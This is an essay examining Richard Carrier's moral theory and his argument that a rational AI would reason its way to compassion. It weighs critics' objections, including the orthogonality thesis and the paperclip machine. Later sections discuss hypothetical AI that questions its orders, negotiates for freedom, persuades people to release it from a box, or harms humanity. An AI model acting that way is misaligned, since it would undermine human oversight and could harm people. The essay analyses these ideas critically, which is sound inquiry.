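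The answer has to depend on Anna's self-regard. If she is honest, she gives up the money and can truthfully think well of herself. If she cheats, she gains $2,000 and becomes someone she would despise if she were the client. On Carrier's theory, she ought to be honest if she would prefer the first outcome when fully informed. Many people probably would. But if Anna admires clever cheats and would like herself more for being one, it seems that, on his theory, she ought to take the money.

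A reader raised a similar case in the comments, suggesting that murdering a homeless addict whom nobody would miss was no worse than swatting a mosquito. Carrier replied that game theory and self-regard both make the murder immoral, and added that "where there's a victim, there's a moral violation". Most people would agree, but under his theory the victim's death gives the killer a reason not to kill only if the killer, when rational and informed, would care about it or suffer for it.

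### Is this still morality?

Massimo Pigliucci, who had quarrelled with Carrier over Atheism Plus, attacked the argument in an October 2013 essay that Science 2.0 republished. He quotes the premises of Carrier's tidied-up version of an argument by the atheist writer Sam Harris, so not all of his criticisms apply to Carrier's own argument. He says that a morality of maximising your own well-being sounds "almost Randian", after Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, and this criticism does apply to Carrier. Kantians, virtue ethicists and utilitarians would all reject such a morality.

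Carrier calls his theory a form of egoism. In the 2025 paper he says that disliking Ayn Rand's morality wouldn't make it false, but that the evidence favours compassion. He distinguishes not caring about other people from caring about them because doing so is good for you.

Pigliucci's stronger objection is that two people could agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about what is right, because they rank their values differently. Carrier attributes all moral disagreement to ignorance or bad reasoning. His best example is women's suffrage. The men who opposed it had false beliefs about women, and better information removed their reasons. But this doesn't show that full information would remove every disagreement. If some disagreements remained, Carrier could say that moral facts differ from person to person, but then two well-informed people could oppose each other and both be right,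 which is close to Pigliucci's point.

*Against Richard Carrier’s Case for Natural Morality*, a longer critique published in Rants Within the Undead God in March 2016, objects that Carrier reduces morality to learning how to get what we most want. It argues that if happiness is the goal, every useful action becomes moral, even clipping your toenails. This result is odd but not contradictory, and Carrier accepts something like it in the 2025 paper, where he says that eating well is moral because it avoids unnecessary harm, and that all behaviour is in some way moral or immoral. He bases morality on what we want because he thinks nothing else could give anyone a reason to act.

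The blog also argues that science can tell people how to satisfy their desires but not what to desire, and that some melancholy people have no interest in happiness. In the 2025 comments, Carrier says that any informed person's highest goal is always self-satisfaction, because whatever state they prefer is the most satisfying one for them, even if they prefer to be dissatisfied. This makes the claim true by definition. If satisfaction is a particular feeling, as Clarke takes it to be, people might want other things more.

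Clarke tests this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people a lifetime of perfect satisfaction through experiences they wrongly believed were real. In one study he cites, only 16% of participants would plug in permanently. This rose to 55% when the question was reworded to remove biases and irrelevant worries. Clarke thinks fully rational people would probably plug in, but almost half still refused after the rewording, so the results are weak support for an almost universal desire.

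### The contented psychopath

The hardest case for Carrier is someone who harms others and is happier for it. A commenter under Pigliucci's original post on Rationally Speaking suggested that some psychopaths lead more fulfilling lives by behaving badly, and that many slave-owners were perfectly comfortable with slavery. According to the commenter, Carrier replied that this was an empirical question, and that if it were true, owning slaves would be moral for those people, but he doubted that it was true. The commenter thought that any definition allowing even this possibility could not be a definition of morality.

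In the 2025 paper, Carrier cites research linking psychopathy with lower well-being, poor relationships and self-defeating behaviour. He argues that psychopaths miss the rewards of compassion and often act against their own interests. Psychopaths may well be worse off on average, but some could still be content. Evidence about human beings is also not enough to establish Carrier's claim about every possible universe.

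He adds in the comments that most psychopaths obey the law because they can foresee that fighting everyone else would end badly. If one won't cooperate, other people have good reason to fight back. That explains why society should restrain a psychopath, but it doesn't give the psychopath a reason to be kind when nobody can retaliate.

Carrier credits the British philosopher Philippa Foot with showing that morality is a system of hypothetical imperatives. Foot saw this difficulty in her 1972 paper on the subject, where she accepted that a person who sees no reason to be moral may be a villain without being inconsistent. According to Clarke, she later repudiated the theory, though Carrier says she never explicitly abandoned it.

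### The definition that does most of the work

Musacchio's sympathetic blog post *‘Objective moral facts exist in all possible universes’* (2025), which compares Carrier's ethics with Buddhism, is perhaps the most detailed response to the paper so far. Musacchio finds the definition of moral facts less contentious than the claim that every rational agent has overriding hypothetical imperatives, but Carrier's argument depends more on the definition. Many philosophers agree that moral requirements override all others, and Clarke starts from that view, but it doesn't follow that whatever overrides everything else is moral.

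Carrier needs that further claim, and he defends it by saying that "moral" means overriding all other imperatives. Clarke defines morality more narrowly, adding that it governs behaviour affecting other people. Carrier's paper treats concern for others as something to discover about morality rather than part of its definition, so a contented slave-owner could be a moral agent in his theory.

Clarke thanks Carrier for help with the thesis and thinks goal theory is probably the true moral system, if there is one. But he calls his own argument for it "plausible, rather than a knockdown", while Carrier calls his a formal proof. The proof is easy to accept for anyone who accepts the definition, since an agent with goals usually has some best way to pursue them. Without the definition, Carrier has shown only that there are facts about what is best for each agent, which many people who reject moral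 realism already believe.

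## How did Carrier come to write about AI, and what does Carrier say about its risks?

Two of Carrier's earlier views lead naturally to AI. *Sense and Goodness without God* gives a physicalist account of the mind, which leaves no obvious reason why a machine couldn't have one. Carrier also intends his moral theory to hold for any rational agent, which would include a rational machine. In comments on his 2025 paper, Carrier recalls that the 2011 chapter on this theory used the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films as an example of an enemy nobody could bargain with.

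The earliest of the main posts with a known date is "How Not to Live in Zardoz", from 30 September 2020, which takes its title from a 1974 science-fiction film. The post has a section called "The General Problem of Moral AI", and Carrier cites it in his 2025 paper for the idea that people may one day live in digital simulations and rewrite the physics there. "The Objective Value Cascade" followed on 21 November 2021 and gives the fullest version of the argument. It refers to a third post, "Will AI Be Our Moses?", as already written, so that post would date from 2021 or earlier, unless Carrier added the reference when he later expanded the text. He doesn't explain in either the 2021 post or the 2025 paper what first drew him to the subject.

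Carrier uses the computer in his 2021 post more as a philosophical device than as a forecast. He opens with the film *Serenity*, in which a drug meant to make a planet's population docile removes all their desires, and they starve to death at their desks. People normally avoid this because evolution gave them desires, but that means someone who concludes that love or knowledge is worth having may only be describing an accident of ancestry. Carrier wants to know whether a mind without that ancestry would reach the same conclusions, and a sentient computer is the cleanest example he can think of.

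### From one value to compassion

A computer with no values would sit inert, so its makers have to give it one value, the desire to know whether anything is worth valuing. The computer then checks whether they were right to do so. It can stay inert and find nothing, or it can look. With no information either way, Carrier puts the chance that there is something worth pursuing at 50%. If there is, a machine that never looked would miss something it would have wanted, so it ought to look. Any chance above zero leads to the same conclusion if looking has no downside.

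The machine next adopts knowledge and rationality, by which Carrier means reaching conclusions without fallacy. It needs both to answer its question and would need them for almost any other goal. Carrier expects it to get this far within about a millisecond.

The fourth value is eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for the good life, which Carrier translates as life satisfaction. Before deciding whether to adopt it, the computer, called Version 0, imagines two possible future selves. Version 1 never feels or cares about happiness, and Version 2 does. Version 0 imagines asking each of them, fully informed and rational, whether it would rather be the other. Version 2 says no because it would lose things it enjoys, but Version 1 says yes because it learns that Version 2 has access to goods it lacks. So Version 0, which doesn't yet care about happiness, programs itself to do so.

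Carrier derives compassion from the same kind of comparison. The computer imagines being alone, in company without compassion, and in company with compassion. Carrier thinks the last is best because it adds the pleasure of sharing other people's joys and takes nothing away, since a sociable machine can still arrange time alone. But a machine that shares other people's feelings also shares their grief, so Carrier would have to show that the joys usually outweigh it. He does say elsewhere in the post that some choices bring both new goods and new evils, and that the machine must weigh the net result.

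Carrier uses the idea of empowerment, meaning the range of options open to an agent, to explain how the machine's compassion would guide its actions. He argues that the machine would try to increase everyone's empowerment, partly because a freer society gives it more options too. Other things being equal, it would free a person trapped in a room, but not a prisoner or even a criminal suspect in a jail cell, because everyone else would lose more options without a working justice system than the prisoner would gain.

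Carrier adds that the machine would see no objective sense in which its own satisfaction matters more than anyone else's. This is a bigger step than he makes it look, because the earlier steps give the machine no reason to count others' satisfaction equally with its own. In those steps it chooses whatever its own future selves would prefer, in keeping with a theory that Carrier himself calls egoist. It could accept that its satisfaction doesn't objectively matter more than a prisoner's and still care only about its own.

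The same comparison of future selves leads Carrier to doubt that anyone could build sentient robots that like being slaves. A robot might love cooking and cleaning, but to do them expertly it would need independent thought, and it would then notice that it would be better off with more freedom. Carrier expects it to negotiate for time off and more intellectual pleasures. This is worrying for anyone hoping to keep control of such a machine, because the reasoning that is supposed to make it moral would also lead it to question its orders.

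### Does the machine have to care already?

One reader tried to put the cascade into numbers. Suppose a machine can choose whether to want tuna, and there is a 50% chance that its world contains any. Wanting tuna and getting it scores 1, wanting it and not getting it scores −1, and not caring scores 0. A machine that picks its desires at random averages 0, while one that first checks for tuna and wants it only if there is some averages 0.5.

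Carrier said this was too confusing to assess, but it is a reasonable model of his argument and exposes a gap in it. The extra half point matters only to a machine that already cares about its score. If it does care, it can do better than 0.5 by wanting whatever its world contains, which scores 1 every time. The same reader saw this problem and suggested that an AI free to edit its goals would give the highest value to things as they are, and then have no reason to act, like the people in *Serenity*. Carrier replied that such a machine would be missing out on a lot and would know it. But it would be missing out only by standards it had chosen not to adopt.

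Lance Bush, a graduate student in social psychology with a background in moral philosophy, raised a more general objection in a comment. Carrier had written that a universe with beings who value things is objectively more valuable than one without them. Bush compared "valuable" with "taller". A thing can only be taller than something else, and he argued that it can likewise only be valuable to someone. He imagined a universe whose inhabitants care only about paperclips, screaming at tables or staring at walls, and are never happy. They value things, but Bush couldn't see what would make their universe worth more than an empty one.

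Carrier answered that he had never claimed that values exist apart from anyone's point of view. He was asking which point of view a computer would choose, and he thought it would choose the one that would give it more satisfaction once adopted. That is a fair correction, but his argument then depends entirely on whether the computer would be motivated by what its future self would enjoy.

Carrier describes this crucial step in two ways. In one, Version 1 always says it would rather be Version 2. In the other, the self without preferences has no opinion and loses the argument because it can't think of a reply. The second account is more believable, but a self that can't reply hasn't agreed. Carrier points out that even a computer indifferent to happiness would accept that, if it did care, it would want to go on caring. But the computer could accept this and remain indifferent, much as a person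 can accept that smokers enjoy cigarettes without wanting to smoke.

His best analogy is a person who has never seen classical art. She can imagine one future self who went to see some and was glad, and another who stayed home and has no argument against going. So she should go, although she doesn't yet know what she would be enjoying. This is good advice for her because she already wants worthwhile experiences. Carrier says the computer's case is "operationally identical" apart from what each has to know in advance, but the computer doesn't already want worthwhile experiences.

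The same difficulty came up in September 2024, in the comments under *The Objective Value Cascade*. A commenter asked why the computer wouldn't choose to have slaves, since it is nice when everyone serves you. Carrier replied that a computer with no desires wouldn't desire even niceness, so it would have no more interest in slaves than in a teapot orbiting Jupiter. By that standard, it would have no interest in friends either. If Carrier lets the machine look ahead to the pleasures of friendship, he must also let it look ahead to the pleasures of domination, and then show that those pleasures are worse for it. He could appeal to game theory, as he does for human beings, but it works best among agents who can hurt each other.

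The machine could also skip the outside world and give itself the feeling of satisfaction, which is the problem of Nozick's experience machine again. Carrier imagines one future self happy alone in a tube and another learning about the universe and working with friends. He says the first, once it understood the second, would recognise that the second's life was richer. A commenter asked why the machine would want to change if it already felt as good as possible. Carrier answered that the machine is looking for true propositions, not feelings, and would soon discover that feelings alone have no objective value, "whereas knowledge and sentient relationships do". This doesn't fit well with the fourth step, where the machine adopted eudaimonia because of how satisfied it would feel. After several exchanges, Carrier banned the commenter for not engaging with the article. Another reader, who had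 enjoyed the article, objected that the banned man had been quoting Carrier's own words and keeping to the point.

### The paperclip machine

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, put a version of it to the economist Bryan Caplan, who quoted it on his blog (Caplan 2016). In this version, a reasoner can work out the means to any end, AIs "are not automatically nice", and moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who recognises a moral truth has some motive to act on it. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could use people's atoms for this without hating them. Caplan agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice and found the other statements too full of jargon to judge.

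Carrier's theory conflicts with the last of Yudkowsky's statements. By his definition of "ought", a perfectly rational machine couldn't recognise its duty and ignore it. But this doesn't stop the paperclip machine, because if it would make paperclips when rational and informed, then by Carrier's definition it ought to make them.

He therefore needs the cascade to change the machine's goals, and the cascade begins with a machine whose only goal is to answer a question. The paperclip machine already has a different goal. When it consults its future selves, the one that still makes paperclips has a good reply to the one that has learned to enjoy friendship: friendship would mean fewer paperclips. Both sides therefore have a case to make, whereas Carrier's argument depends on one side having none.

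In the comments, Carrier suggests a test for strange values like screaming at tables. The computer should model a world with the value and one without it, and ask the fully informed inhabitants of each whether they would rather live in the other. He accepts that sometimes neither group would want to move, and says there is then no objective difference between the worlds. That is harmless when the disagreement is about beauty, but the paperclip machine wouldn't want to move either, so the test seems unable to find anything wrong with it.

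A reader of the 2025 announcement pursued the same issue without mentioning machines. He asked whether ending humanity would be moral for a powerful agent who wants that outcome, runs no risk of failure or retaliation, and would get lasting satisfaction from succeeding. Carrier asked why the agent would want this, and said the first step was to talk to it and look for a compromise. When the reader insisted on the conditions he had set, Carrier called the goal "objectively pointless" and anyone who held it insane.

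The reader had anticipated this. He argued that if being rational means only being consistent, informed and good at reaching your goals, it doesn't rule out any goal. He added that a definition of rationality that also rules out wanting people dead has a moral commitment built into it. Carrier referred him back to the cascade, but as it stands, the cascade doesn't rule out that goal without such a commitment.

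In *Moral Realism* (2011), a blog post about an earlier version of Carrier's theory, the physicist Sean Carroll wrote that "Bears are scary" is true for you or me, but not for Superman. He was illustrating how Carrier's moral facts depend on the person as well as the world, and he wasn't persuaded by them. Carrier's case for honesty and compassion relies heavily on what other people can do to a cheat, but a sufficiently powerful AI, like Superman, would have little to fear from anyone it wronged.

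In a paper on superintelligent machines, the philosopher David Chalmers left open whether Kant or Hume was right about reason and values. According to a summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, he thought that if Kant was right, people would have less control over such a machine's values, but a more rational machine would have better ones. Carrier tries to reach Kant's conclusion from a starting point closer to Hume's. He starts from desires and tries to show that reason leads every agent to the same basic ones.

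Yudkowsky once had a similar hope. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he says that in 1999 he believed he could work out what was right given enough facts and time to reason, and he calls that earlier self "massively mistaken about the nature of morality". He was in one way more cautious then than Carrier is, because he allowed that morality might turn out to require human extinction. Carrier is confident that it will require compassion and honesty, and says in the 2025 paper that even agents who could rewrite all their emotions at will would always choose both.

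### Starting values, boxes and harm

Carrier is more cautious about AI that people might actually build. In the comments on the 2025 paper, he says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do, could be one of the "extremely bizarre exceptions" to the agreement he expects among rational agents. For that reason, he thinks developers need to think hard about its starting values. He says those values, and what the machine can reason itself into and out of, are as essential to safety as the design of a car or an oil refinery.

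Carrier holds that reason corrects a machine's values, but that the starting values still matter a great deal because bad ones can leave the machine permanently stuck in an irrational way of deciding. He made a similar point in 2021 about a computer programmed to look for the worst possible state, which would never find out that there were better ones. This is sensible, but it weakens the cascade considerably, because reason then corrects only those machines whose makers gave them values that allow correction. An advocate of the orthogonality thesis could accept that.

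It also brings Carrier closer to the idea of Friendly AI, an older term linked with Yudkowsky for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky tried to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, he rejects the idea of a selfish AI with a conscience added to restrain it: "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI." Carrier agrees that the starting design matters, but he thinks a much smaller one could be enough. Developers would build in curiosity, and the machine would then work out a conscience for itself. If he is wrong about the later steps, they will have built a machine that reasons very well but has no particular interest in people.

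Their disagreement matters most for what information a machine should have access to. Some people who worry about AI have proposed "boxing" it, or cutting it off from the outside world. Carrier says that this can't be done, and that anyone who thinks it can is too dangerous to be allowed to develop AI. Chalmers had doubts about boxing too, because a boxed AI is useful only if some information gets out, and one that can talk to people might persuade them to release it. Carrier also objects that a machine with restricted information will make more mistakes about what it ought to do. That follows if knowledge improves a machine's values. If the orthogonality thesis is right, more knowledge just makes the machine better at achieving the goals it already has, and giving it full access could be the worst thing to do.

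"I am not an existential threat guy," Carrier writes. He says that neither hostile nor friendly AI will destroy the world, but that AI will do harm, which is reason enough not to develop irrational AGI foolishly. He gives no argument in the comment that the harm will be limited. The comparison with cars and refineries may make limited harm seem more likely than it is, because a refinery can't resist being shut down. His answer to a hostile AI that can't be bargained with is total war, but he doesn't explain why people should expect to win.

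One reader of the 2021 post hoped that someone would test the cascade on real computers. The result would be hard to interpret, because if a machine that started with the single value harmed people, Carrier could answer that it had reasoned badly or lacked information, which he thinks are the only reasons anyone behaves immorally. But if that is so, the cascade offers no reassurance about any machine that falls short of his ideal reasoner.
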